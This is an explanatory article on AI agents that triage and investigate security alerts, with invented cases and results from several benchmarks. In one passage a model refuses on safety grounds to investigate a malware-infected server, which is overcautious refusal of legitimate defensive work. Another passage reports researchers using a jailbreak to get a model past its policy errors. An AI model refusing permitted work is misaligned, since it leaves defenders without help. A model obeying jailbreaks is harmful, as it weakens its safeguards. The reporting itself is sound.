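# AI agents in the security operations centre: triage, investigation, containment and human review

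## What a security operations centre does and what AI agents add

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for attacks and respond to them. Banks, hospitals, universities and government departments run their own SOC or pay an outside firm for the service. The SANS training institute's yearly poll, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), found that 79% of SOCs work around the clock. A fully staffed SOC most often has two to ten people.

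Since 2025, software companies have sold AI agents to security operations centres (SOCs). An agent here is a language model that runs tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the results so far. In a SOC, agents take over part of the work of judging and investigating possible attacks, and some also act against an attack without waiting for a person.

### The route of one alert

This invented example shows how the work normally goes. At 2:10 a.m., a laptop in a company's finance department runs a command in PowerShell, the scripting tool that comes with Windows. The command is encoded, so nobody can read it at a glance. Attackers encode commands to hide what they do, but administrators and software installers also do it for routine technical reasons. Every laptop in the company has an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, a program that records what the machine does and compares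 it with a set of rules. One of the rules covers encoded commands, so the program raises an alert, a notice that some activity may be an attack.

The alert appears in the company's SIEM (security information and event management) system. A SIEM collects telemetry, the recorded activity of machines, accounts and networks, and makes it searchable. It also raises its own alerts, for instance when one account logs in from two distant countries within an hour. Endpoint and SIEM alerts create much of a SOC's work. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, asked respondents to select everything that triggers a response from their SOC team. The most common answer was endpoint alerts (86%), followed by automated SIEM alerts (78%) and reports from the organisation's own users (77%), while 63% selected hunting for attacks that had set off no alert.

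A first-tier analyst, often the most junior person on shift, then triages the alert, which means deciding whether to close it or pass it on for deeper work. The analyst checks whose laptop it is, which program started PowerShell, what the decoded command does and whether the machine has contacted an unfamiliar address. If all this looks harmless, the analyst closes the alert as benign. This decision matters because nobody may look at the alert again.

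If the alert does not look harmless, the analyst escalates it to the second tier. Analysts there have more time for each case, and they work out how the command reached the laptop, what it fetched, and whether the employee's account has been used anywhere it should not have been. Some SOCs have a third tier for the hardest cases and for threat hunting. Once someone concludes that the attack is real, the team contains it, for example by disconnecting the laptop from the network or disabling the account, and then cleans and restores the machine. Small teams merge these tiers, and others outsource the first. Crowley notes that organisations often hire an outside firm to monitor at night, or to do first-line triage and escalate to internal staff.

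Security teams used playbooks to automate parts of this work long before language models. A playbook is a response procedure written in advance that runs the same way each time an event triggers it. Software that runs playbooks is called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). For the laptop, a playbook might look up the address in a database of known malicious ones, add the employee's name and department to the alert, open a ticket and send a message to the team's chat channel. This saves the analyst a lot of copying and pasting. But playbooks need upkeep, and one that covers only the generic form of a problem is little help with unusual cases.

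### Why volume is the problem

Most alerts do not come from a successful attack. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), the standard reference on this, predates the current agents and draws on a survey of 20 SOC practitioners and interviews with 21. Those samples are too small to establish a rate, so the number in the title is best read as a measure of how the work feels. The study does establish a distinction between false alarms and benign triggers, which people in the trade often blur. A false alarm in the strict sense is an alert with none of the activity the rule is meant to detect behind it. In a benign trigger, the rule works as intended and the activity happened, but it has a legitimate explanation. Practitioners complained of false positives but attributed most of them to benign triggers.

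Whether a false alarm comes from a faulty rule or a benign trigger affects what automation can do. An engineer can fix a faulty rule, but benign triggers are harder to eliminate. An installer and an intruder can both run encoded commands that set off the same rule, and switching it off would lose both alerts. Telling them apart takes knowledge of the organisation, such as who administers which machines, what the IT department changed this week and whether this employee travels. An analyst has to collect that information from several systems for every alert.

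*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, provides counts, whereas earlier work had relied on interviews. They worked with the SOC of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois and analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, or more than 60,000 a day. The centre's records contained only 227 reports of true attacks from 2002 to 2022. The alerts were raw notices from a network monitor at an unusually open research site, so the ratio can't be assumed to hold at a bank, for example, but it gives an idea of how rare real attacks are among alerts.

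Recent figures on uninvestigated alerts come from companies with products to sell. Microsoft's *The Agentic SOC* (2026) reports that teams leave 42% of alerts uninvestigated and that analysts spend more than 20% of their time gathering data by hand. *Agentic SOC explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, cites a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, which a seller of AI SOC software commissioned. In that survey, 74% of organisations received 50 or more alerts a day, and the average organisation left about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. Sixty per cent said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter. The 28% and 42% figures are too far apart for either to deserve much trust, but it is less doubtful that many alerts go uninvestigated. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), academics who did their fieldwork inside a working SOC, also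 describe the false alarms there as overwhelming.

### A playbook, an assistant and an agent on the same alert

Vendors use "AI" to mean several different things, and applying each to the finance laptop case helps show how they differ. Suppose now that the program that started PowerShell has the name of an updater the SOC has never seen before.

A playbook looks up the file in a database of known malware, then checks the updater's name against a list of approved programs, last revised in the spring. It finds no entry in either. It has no step for a program that is neither known to be bad nor approved, so it takes its default action, perhaps opening a ticket for a person to read in the morning. One advantage of this rigidity is that anyone can read the playbook beforehand and know exactly what it will do.

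An assistant is a language model that answers the analyst's questions. The analyst pastes in the encoded command and asks what it does, and within seconds the assistant explains that the command downloads a file and runs it. When the analyst asks about the address, the assistant answers that it is not on any list of malicious sites. This may save a junior analyst half an hour. But the analyst still directs the investigation, and if a tired analyst does not think to ask who else has this updater, the assistant will probably not check.

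An agent begins with the same alert and no fixed list of steps. It decodes the command and, because an unfamiliar updater started it, searches the telemetry for other machines with the same program. It finds thirty-nine, all in the engineering department and all with the program installed since Tuesday. That pattern suggests a software rollout, so the agent searches the IT department's change records and finds one, for a new drawing program. The finance laptop is not on the rollout's list of machines, and its copy of the updater contacted an address that none of the others used. The agent chooses each query based on the result of the one before. It then gives its verdict, the stated conclusion that an alert is malicious or benign. Here the verdict should be malicious, but the design does not guarantee that. An agent that stopped after finding the rollout would have closed the alert as benign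 and given a reasonable explanation.

Vendors make much the same distinction. *The dawn of agentic AI in security operations* (Chakravarty and Ganti, Google, 2025) says that assistive AI mainly helps analysts with their work, whereas agentic AI can identify, reason through and carry out tasks by itself, with human analysts kept "in the loop". Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* contrasts agents with SOAR and its "rigid, pre-scripted playbooks". The word "agent" is older than language models. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier software agents relied on predefined rules and adapted poorly to anything else, which would make many of them playbooks in the sense used here.

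Actual products combine the three. Elastic's *Streamlining the Security Analyst Experience* describes a chat agent for first- and second-tier analysts, fixed workflows that resemble SOAR, and agents that can start those workflows. In Elastic's illustration, the system isolates a machine from the network before the analyst reads the first message about the attack. A language model may therefore now trigger a containment step that somebody scripted years ago. Elastic tells its customers to work out beforehand what data an agent can reach, what actions it can take and what happens if it behaves unexpectedly. To understand what a product does, a buyer can ask whether a script, the analyst or the model picks the next query.

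### Where the name came from, and what is on sale

Accounts of the phrase "agentic SOC" usually start with a post by Chakravarty and Ganti, which Google published on 28 April 2025 for the RSA security conference. The post is an early dated use, but it does not prove that Google coined the term. On 11 April, S&P Global (2025) had already described security products moving from assistants to software that reasons, uses tools and takes actions, though it judged the autonomous SOC to be still some way off.

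The research firm Gartner prefers the term "AI SOC agents". Its analysts Eric Ahlm and Jeremy D'Hoinne defined the category in *Innovation Insight: AI SOC Agents*, a note of 16 October 2025 that the vendor Sangfor redistributes with its own marketing. TechIntelPro's *7AI Named Sample Vendor in Gartner Hype Cycle 2025* (2025) had already reported it as a Gartner category in July. The note lists 25 providers, some aiming to automate whole workflows and others to support existing staff. Ahlm and D'Hoinne are sceptical of both approaches. They call the claimed benefits "mostly unproven", warn that the agents are prone to hallucinations, and say that today's products do not replace human operators. They advise customers to take one-year subscriptions and not to tie the purchase to staff cuts. The note is informed opinion, based on conversations with organisations considering such agents and on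 vendors' demonstrations and customer case studies, and does not include a test of accuracy.

Google's own record shows the distance between announcement and product. Chakravarty and Ganti set out nine functions that agents might perform:

- data management
- alert triage
- investigation
- response
- threat research
- threat hunting
- malware analysis
- exposure management
- detection engineering, the writing and tuning of the rules that raise alerts

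The post presents this as a vision. Its actual products were two agents, one for triaging alerts and one for analysing malware, which Google expected to preview for selected customers in the second quarter of 2025. The alert agent did enter preview that year, according to Google Cloud's *Announcing new capabilities for enabling defenders and securing AI innovation*. By June 2026, Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* declared that the agentic SOC "is here" and listed triage, threat hunting and detection engineering as work the product handles autonomously. Vectra AI reports that Google's trial documentation of August 2026 describes only one agent, for triage and investigation, with a limit of ten runs an hour. The trial may not include everything Google sells, and Vectra AI, as a rival, has an interest in making Google's product look limited. Triage and investigation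 are still the best documented part of the vision, from announcement to use.

Microsoft offers a ready-made Phishing Triage Agent, which reads the suspicious emails that employees report, dismisses the benign ones and escalates the rest. Microsoft says its internal security team uses custom agents to investigate 75% of incoming incidents autonomously, but it gives no figure for how often they are right. Customers have alternatives to specialist start-ups. According to Gartner's note, SIEM vendors now build similar functions into their products, outside monitoring firms use them in their services, and large organisations with the skills can write their own.

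### What the two SANS surveys measured

Articles about AI in the SOC often quote two surveys that SANS published in the summer of 2026. Crowley's SOC survey covers 444 practitioners, about 150 of whom also completed a longer second part on technology and metrics. It also has a separate module for 69 senior executives. Bromiley's AI survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (2026), covers 536 practitioners and has a module for 57 security leaders.

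| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Crowley: "Is AI/ML a defined part of your SOC operations?" | Yes, 36%; in use but outside the defined workflow, 43%; prohibited or unsure, 21% |
| Bromiley, to those using AI: "How would you characterize your AI deployment maturity?" | Pilot, 21%; early production, 33%; mature production, 27%; mission-critical, 11%; fully autonomous, 7% |
| Bromiley: how many times in the last 12 months "an AI security tool provided guidance that led your team in the wrong direction" | Never, 32%; 1–5 times, 23%; 6–10, 20%; 11–20, 13%; more than 20, 9% |
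| Bromiley: confidence in AI security decisions "without human interaction", by task (all that apply) | Threat classification, 49%; alert triage, 37%; incident response, 37%; confirming a real threat, 30% |

The most widely quoted figure is the 79% of respondents who use AI, the sum of the first two answers in the top row. It is weak evidence about agents because the question covers machine learning of every kind. An analyst who pastes log lines into a chatbot counts as much as a SOC that lets an agent close alerts overnight. Vectra AI cites a Gartner estimate of June 2026 that AI SOC agents had reached only 1% to 5% of their market. If that is even roughly correct, most of the 79% are using other kinds of AI.

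Bromiley's headline figure also needs care. He reports that 78% of practitioners actively use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% in 2025, but the 536 respondents came only from organisations that were already implementing AI or planning to. He also works for Prophet Security, one of the 25 providers on Gartner's list. His biography in the report names this employer, which is only a partial disclosure. The SANS (2026) release lists fourteen sponsors for the survey, including Google and Microsoft.

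The results are unflattering for a report with such backing. The share of practitioners who see significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% to 63% in a year. Respondents named false positives, trouble recognising new kinds of threat, and confident output that was wrong. The rise may partly reflect heavier use, since people who rely on a tool more find more of its faults. The count of bad leads also comes without a total, so eleven could be out of fifty or fifty thousand. Incident investigation had become the most common use, at 47%.

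Bromiley also asked how teams judge whether the AI works. The most common measure was savings of time and money, at 45%. Only 25% track recall, the share of real attacks that the AI catches. Without tracking recall, a SOC could see its queue shrink and not know whether the AI had closed alerts about real attacks.

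## How an agent investigates an alert, and what it fails to find

An agent can close an alert about a real attack because it misread the records it had, or because it never fetched the records that mattered. Following one investigation from start to finish shows where each mistake can happen.

In this invented example, Hanna works in accounts payable at a company in Manchester. At 9:42 on a Tuesday morning, somebody signs in to her email account from Lisbon. Nobody has used the account from Portugal before. At 9:51, a new rule in her mailbox begins forwarding some of her messages to an address outside the company. Hanna may be travelling and want her work mail in a private account, which would break company policy but not be an attack. Or a thief may be reading suppliers' invoices to pose as a supplier and ask for payment into a new bank account.

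### The loop, step by step

The first two steps need no language model. At intake, the SIEM groups the sign-in alert with the forwarding alert because they concern the same account and came within ten minutes of each other. It passes them on as a structured record of the account, the times, the network address and the names of the detection rules. Ordinary software then uses fixed lookups, much as a playbook would, to add Hanna's job, her manager, the laptop registered to her and whether she has administrator rights. Her job matters because a thief gains more from a forwarding rule in accounts payable than from one in most other departments.

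The model now reads all this, together with instructions from the vendor and the customer, and writes down hypotheses. In Hanna's case, the two hypotheses are travel and account takeover. A hypothesis is useful if some record could contradict it. For instance, if Hanna is travelling, her laptop should not be in Manchester.

A language model only produces text and cannot search anything itself. To investigate an alert, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. For example, it might request an account's sign-in records for the last 30 days. Ordinary software checks the request, runs it with whatever permissions the customer has granted, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model revises its hypothesis based on the result and writes another request. The loop ends when the model writes a verdict or the software reaches a limit on queries,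 time or cost.

For Hanna's account, the agent runs five queries:

| Query | Result | Effect on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins to the account over the last 30 days | All came from Manchester until today. Hanna's laptop signed in from the office at 8:55, 47 minutes before the Lisbon sign-in. | Hanna cannot have reached Lisbon in that time. She may be using a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another place. |
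| Owner of the Lisbon network address | A firm that rents out servers. The address does not belong to the company's own VPN. | The VPN explanation is weaker, although Hanna could have a private one. |
| Device behind the Lisbon sign-in | An unfamiliar browser on a machine the company does not manage. It presented a valid session token, the data that keeps a browser signed in, so the mail service did not ask for a password or a second factor. | Takeover is now more likely. Somebody may have copied the token from Hanna's browser. |
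| Mailbox log entries for the forwarding rule | The Lisbon session created the rule. It forwards messages containing "invoice" or "payment" and moves the originals to a folder Hanna never opens. | Takeover explains every record so far. A private VPN would not explain why anyone should hide the originals from Hanna. |
| Other accounts that the Lisbon address has used | None. | The attack seems limited to one account. |

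The model classifies the alert as malicious and proposes ending all the account's sessions, resetting the password and deleting the rule. This proposal is another request in a fixed format, and the customer's settings determine whether the software carries it out at once or holds it for a person. Finally, the model writes a summary for the case file, which can contain errors that are not in the raw query results. The software stores those results separately, each with its query.

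The agent also missed that at 9:47, between the sign-in and the new rule, the intruder gave an outside app permission to read Hanna's mail. This set off no alert, and none of the five queries would have shown it. By the fourth query, the takeover hypothesis already explained everything the agent had seen, so the agent had no obvious reason to continue. Its verdict is correct, but the app's permission survives a password reset, and the intruder is still reading the invoices on Wednesday.

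### One model, several roles or a fixed workflow

Designs differ in how much of this loop they leave to a single model. In the simplest, one model plans, queries and judges within one continuous text. Researchers call this a ReAct loop because the model alternates between reasoning and acting. It is cheap to run and can follow any line of inquiry. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) argue in *CORTEX* that a single model often falters on long investigations because it has to interpret logs, gather context and reach a decision all at once.

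Their own system, CORTEX, divides the work among several agents. One agent reads the alert and assigns it to one or more of seven workflows, such as unusual cloud sign-ins or newly created users. Each workflow has an agent that gathers evidence and applies set criteria. Two sign-ins count as geographically impossible, for example, if they are more than 500 miles apart and too close in time for someone to have travelled between them. Hanna's account would meet this criterion. A last agent combines the findings and follows a cautious rule, escalating the alert if any workflow's agent recommends it.

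Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations from working SOCs, using the analysts' decisions as the correct answers. They compared it with two single-model setups, one that saw only the alert and one that had the same tools as CORTEX. Their main measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision (the share of escalated alerts that needed escalation) and is low if either is low.

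| System | F1 on alerts that needed escalation | False-positive rate | Median time per alert | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no tools | 0.61 | 29.8% | 28 seconds | 2,100 |
| One model with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 45 seconds | 4,152 |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 152 seconds | 23,600 |

CORTEX did better on both measures of quality, but it took more than three times as long as the single model with tools and used almost six times as many tokens, the units of text that providers usually charge for. Some of the gain may come from the written criteria that CORTEX's agents had for each type of alert, rather than from dividing the work. The single models had general instructions and a few worked examples instead.

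The false-positive column is also hard to interpret. The paper calculates the rate from wrong "non-actionable" predictions, which would ordinarily count as missed attacks, not false alarms. The main results do not report recall separately, so readers can't tell from the F1 scores how many real attacks CORTEX missed. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a vendor, and so have an interest in the result.

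A third design leaves more of the investigation's steps to ordinary software. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a workflow with three roles, all filled by the same model under different instructions. The software first runs an overview query that counts events and lists the most active addresses. The Investigator then chooses up to four queries from a prepared list, may write one of its own, and must supply keywords for a search of the plain-text logs. The software runs these requests, but queries can only read data, must stay within a set period and return just a few rows. The Summary role condenses the results. The Verdict role receives only this summary and can answer malicious, benign or uncertain, or send the case back for one more round.

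The test used a deliberately uninformative alert, "Suspicious behaviour", and two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server. One set covered an attack that included repeated password guessing, and the other covered a quiet period. Four small models each investigated each set 100 times. With the workflow, they called the attack malicious in 370 of 400 runs and benign in 7. Without the workflow, when they had only the alert and the overview, they never called the attack malicious. The paper's text calls these failures benign verdicts, but its table lists 264 of the 400 runs as "uncertain" and 136 as "benign".

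On the quiet logs, the workflow produced only two malicious verdicts in 400 runs, but 172 runs ended in "uncertain". GPT-5-mini was right about the attack in every run but undecided about the quiet period in every run, so it would have sent every harmless alert back to a person. Eilertsen and colleagues, who call the system a proof of concept, prefer uncertain verdicts to wrong ones. That is reasonable for a first version, but GPT-5-mini would save a SOC little work. The hundred repetitions measure how consistently a model handles one attack and can't establish how it would handle a different one.

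The two papers used different alerts, models and scores, so their results do not show which design is better. A verdict depends more on what the agent fetches when the alert contains less information. This is probably why tools made a much bigger difference in the Oslo test, where the alert contained almost no information, than in the CORTEX test, where alerts included details such as the user, the address and the command.

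Like the playbook, prepared queries and workflows handle unusual cases poorly. A workflow for suspicious sign-ins that always lists newly authorised apps would have found the thief's second way into Hanna's mailbox, but a workflow without that query would probably miss such apps every time.

### What agents leave behind on a compromised machine

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents find everything an intruder has done. The researchers set up ten cloud servers, eight running Linux and two running Windows, and attacked each one over a real network. On one server, for example, the attacker guessed the administrator's password, installed a program that mines cryptocurrency, and set it to restart in three different ways. The researchers then took a snapshot of each disk.

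An agent received the frozen disk, along with a security product's alerts, its list of software vulnerabilities and its check of the server's settings. The agent had to report how the attacker got in, what the attacker left behind and which weaknesses remained, and then write a cleanup plan. By design, only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions could set off an alert. The agent could find the rest only by searching the disk for the traces they left.

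Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints for grading the reports, each covering one thing a good investigator should find or fix. A detection checkpoint is worth up to three points, one each for finding the problem, giving sufficient evidence and naming the right cause. A checkpoint for the cleanup plan is worth up to two, one each for the step being correct and complete. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, graded every report against the checkpoints, and the researchers averaged their scores.

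The judges were models, and one of them, Opus 4.7, was also among the models being graded, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the scores were reliable. Any two judges gave the same score on 72% to 75% of checkpoints, and no judge noticeably favoured models from its own developer. A human expert also graded ten reports on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores, and differed from them by an average of 0.15 points. This is good agreement, but there was only one expert, so it is unknown how much two humans would have differed. Each checkpoint is also a narrow question, such as whether the report found a particular malicious file, which is easier to grade than the overall quality of an investigation.

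The researchers ran 23 models, all in the same agent software. No model found and planned to fix everything on any of the ten servers. The best, Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4%, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. That average covers only nine servers, because Opus 4.7 refused on safety grounds to investigate the tenth, which contained a self-spreading malicious software package. If the refusal counts as zero, its score falls to about 65%, below the 68% of its predecessor Opus 4.6, which completed all ten. For a SOC handling an incident, zero seems fairer, since a refusal leaves the team without a report.

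Across all 23 models, detection averaged 75.4% for intrusion entities, meaning malicious programs, files and network addresses, but only 58.8% for persistence mechanisms, which let an attacker survive a restart or a cleanup. Examples of persistence mechanisms include a scheduled task, an extra login key or a line added to a startup file. A running mining program tends to set off alerts because it uses the processor and contacts outside addresses, while a changed startup file does nothing until the next login. Agents traced the alerts to their causes and rarely searched the rest of the disk. The agent missed the app in Hanna's mailbox in the same way, by not looking beyond what had caused the alert.

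The cleanup plans had similar gaps. They usually began with the right step, such as stopping the malicious process or deleting its file, but many left out changing the stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's outside connection or checking that the server still worked afterwards. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% on detection and 36.0% on planning.

These scores look better beside those of a commercial scanner that compares files on the disk with databases of known threats, which got 43.6% on intrusion entities and 2.1% on persistence. Agents find much that a scanner misses, so a team that relies on scanners alone would gain from adding an agent. But every server in the test had been attacked, so the benchmark gives little indication of how often an agent would report an intrusion on a clean machine.

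Agents miss persistence partly because of how they investigate, and a written procedure can narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues gave some models a general routine based on the practice of a working incident-response team, with no file names or answers from the test. Opus 4.7's detection of persistence rose from 68% to 88%, and GPT-5.4's planning score on the server with the guessed password rose from 26% to 83%. But the same routine lowered GLM-5.1's detection score by 12 points on one server and 11 on another. The researchers suspect that it looked for traces only in the listed categories. The procedure seems well worth having, but a SOC should test it with the model it uses.

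### Hunting without an alert

An alert about Hanna's account provides a name and a time, which cut millions of records down to a few dozen. In threat hunting, the agent starts with only the logs. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) tested models on this task in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*. They combined recordings of 106 real attack procedures on Windows machines into simulated campaigns, and changed the times and names so that models could not rely on having seen the recordings before. For each campaign, the agent got a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records with no hints about what to look for. It had to write its own queries and submit the exact time of every malicious event.

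The answer key came from Sigma rules, detection rules in a format that many security products share. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events in every category of attacker behaviour, such as stealing passwords or collecting files. The paper describes this as the minimum for letting an agent work unsupervised.

All five models failed by a wide margin. Claude Opus 4.6, the best, flagged an average of 3.8% of malicious events and reached the 50% mark in 5 of 13 categories. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not reach it in any category. No run of any model found all the malicious events.

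A separate release of the benchmark, with 11 models, gave a figure that looks much better. *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found an average of 46% of the attack evidence in each category. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* gives this as a coverage score of 0.46 and adds that the model found 4.49% of the individual events. Anyone quoting the benchmark should say which measure they mean. Counting individual events may be stricter than the job requires. If one attack step leaves hundreds of nearly identical records, an analyst who finds ten of them has understood the step but would score badly. The coverage score is probably closer to what a SOC needs, but even the best model missed more than half of the evidence by that measure.

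Hunting is harder than following an alert. Ordinary administration can look like an intruder exploring the network, and two records that are significant only together can lie tens of thousands of rows apart. The hunter also gets no signal that the work is finished, because the number of malicious events is unknown. Attackers know a break-in has worked when the machine carries out their commands, and an agent with an alert can at least stop when it has explained that alert. Each hunt allowed 50 queries, but some models stopped well before that because, Jacobs reports, they judged the task complete.

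More expensive models found more events. Black Hat MEA puts the average cost of a hunt at $17.98 with Opus 4.6 and $0.19 with Gemini 3 Flash, which found about a third as many.

The benchmark comes from Simbian, a company that sells AI for security operations, and its co-author Ambuj Kumar is Simbian's founder and chief executive. Its conclusion, that a model fails without extra software around it, is also the company's sales pitch. Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, quotes Kumar as claiming 95% accuracy for Simbian's product with real customers, but gives no evidence for it. The tested models ran in a simple ReAct loop with little help, so the result may not hold for a well-built product. Still, the finding points in the same direction as that of SecRespond, whose authors work for a different company and used a different kind of data.

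Newer models do much better when someone else supplies the questions. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave agents a public training exercise from the software company Splunk, with 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%. The strongest models achieved most of their success within about 20 tool calls per question. Doubling the money budgeted for DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

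These results don't show that the problem of incomplete investigations has been solved, because the exercise specifies what the agent must find, offers a hint after each wrong answer (deducting points for it), and supplies facts from earlier in the case for 23 of the 31 questions. The exercise is also old and public. When Kassianik and colleagues took the tools away, some models still answered many of the questions, presumably because the answers had appeared in their training data. No model was tested on both the exercise and Simbian's benchmark, so some of the difference may be due to progress between model generations. The results do suggest that current models can answer specific questions about the logs quite well, and that working out which questions to ask is harder.

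Reading the logs is still a source of error. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, June 2026) removes the search from the task. The researchers, from Google and two American universities, cut logs from 51 attack and harmless scenarios into chunks and gave the model every chunk, so a missed attack could not be the result of failing to query the right logs.

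The hardest task was detecting lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one machine to get into another. In the part of the test drawn from a large public set of attack logs, the best of five models found 7 of 19 such movements and raised 30 false alarms. GPT-5 raised only three false alarms but found one movement. Data theft was easier to detect, and GPT-5 and its smaller version found both cases in the same logs without a false alarm. All five models date from 2025, and they read each chunk of the logs in isolation and could not look up a suspicious address elsewhere. A current agent that can run follow-up queries might well do better.

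When a model found an attack, its explanation was usually accurate. False alarms were the larger problem, and Anand and colleagues trace many of them to unusual names and bursts of activity, which are both common on healthy machines. When asked only whether a chunk of those public logs showed an attack, every model caught all five attacks, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 of the 145 harmless chunks and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116.

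## Triage verdicts: how often agents are right

An agent can investigate an alert incompletely and still be right to close or escalate it, so the thoroughness of its investigations and the accuracy of its verdicts are separate questions. In Hanna's case, the agent overlooked the outside app but called the alert malicious, which kept the case open. If it had closed the alert, probably nobody would have looked at her mailbox until a supplier complained about a missing payment.

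### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A verdict has four possible outcomes, depending on what the agent decides and whether a real attack caused the alert.

| | Agent escalates | Agent closes |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | Caught attack | Missed attack |
| Harmless alert | Needless escalation | Correct dismissal |

Harmless alerts include those caused by faulty rules and those triggered by benign activity. An agent's "uncertain" answer counts as an escalation because it leaves the alert to a person.

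Researchers and vendors use several measures to summarise these four counts. The last column below gives each measure for an imaginary SOC that receives 10,000 alerts, 100 of them from real attacks, and closes all 10,000 unread.

| Measure | Calculation | Closing all 10,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Caught attacks ÷ all real attacks | 0% |
| Precision | Caught attacks ÷ all escalated alerts | Undefined, since nothing is escalated |
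| Share of dismissals that are truly benign | Correct dismissals ÷ all closed alerts | 99% |
| Share of alerts sent to people | Escalated alerts ÷ all alerts | 0% |
| Accuracy | (Caught attacks + correct dismissals) ÷ all alerts | 99% |

A SOC can miss every attack and still have an accuracy of 99% when harmless alerts far outnumber attacks. The share of dismissed alerts that are truly benign is high for the same reason, and the share of alerts sent to people can be low, which looks efficient. Of these measures, only recall, the share of attacks caught, reveals the failure. Recall alone can also mislead, because an agent that escalates every alert has perfect recall but saves nobody any work.

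The problem also appears in published results. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 network alerts using SIABench, a benchmark from researchers at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency. The agent received a recording of the network traffic around each alert and had to decide whether the alert was real. The alerts came from two older traffic collections, one with 50 attacks and 50 harmless alerts, and the other with 5 attacks and 30 harmless alerts. The bottom row, added here for comparison, shows the score for closing every alert.

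| Model | Balanced set: attacks caught | Balanced set: harmless alerts closed | Second set: attacks caught | Second set: harmless alerts closed | Second set: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 | 51.4% |
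| Closing everything | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 5 | 30 of 30 | 85.7% |

On the second set, DeepSeek-Reasoner caught four of the five attacks but had the same accuracy as a system that marks every alert harmless. GPT-5 was 97.1% accurate but also missed one of the five attacks. Five attacks are too few to estimate recall. Over both sets, GPT-5 did very well, catching 52 of 55 attacks and closing all 80 harmless alerts.

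The conditions were also easy, because the relevant traffic arrived with the alert and the agent never had to work out which records to fetch. GPT-5 also raised policy errors on some of the benchmark's material, and Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety rules, to make it finish. A SOC would be unlikely to want its alert queue to depend on one. A separate part of the benchmark had 25 deeper incidents with several questions each. The best model on that part, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered about 82% of the questions correctly in an average incident but got every question right in only 8 of the 25.

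### Amazon's test of its own agent

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services tested an agent on a larger set of alerts. They built 794 simulated cases from 129 patterns in the company's records of past incidents. For each case, software set up a realistic cloud environment and carried out either an attack or legitimate work that resembles one, such as an administrator's unusual but authorised changes. A language model produced variations on each pattern, and security engineers rejected about 15% of these because they were unrealistic or had too little evidence. One engineer labelled each case and a second reviewed the label.

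The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14 of 475, and closed 73.4% of the harmless alerts, needlessly escalating 85 of 319. It did worst on alerts about malicious programs running inside a virtual server, closing only 47.8% of the harmless ones. The agent tended to escalate when it lacked evidence, and it could read only CloudTrail, Amazon's log of actions in a cloud account, which does not record what programs do inside a server.

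Begimher and colleagues report a headline rate of 73.4% for harmless alerts closed by the agent, which may be slightly too high. Their results for each of the four types of case imply an overall rate of about 69%, and they do not explain the difference.

The test also counted the agent's new findings, meaning facts that were not in the alert and that the agent needed a tool to discover, for example that a thief had used stolen credentials to get into a second cloud account. The agent averaged 5.67 new findings per case, which the researchers report as 41.9% of those their engineers had listed. The percentage also looks too high, because it equals the score for the best of the four types of case, and the other three scored between 18.0% and 35.7%. Weighting the four scores by their number of attacks gives about 34%.

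By either figure, the agent usually reached the right verdict without reporting most of what there was to find. That can be good enough for triage, since one solid piece of evidence justifies an escalation. But a SOC can infer little about the quality of an investigation from a correct verdict. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a different task, where models sometimes identified the stage of an attack correctly from flawed reasoning.

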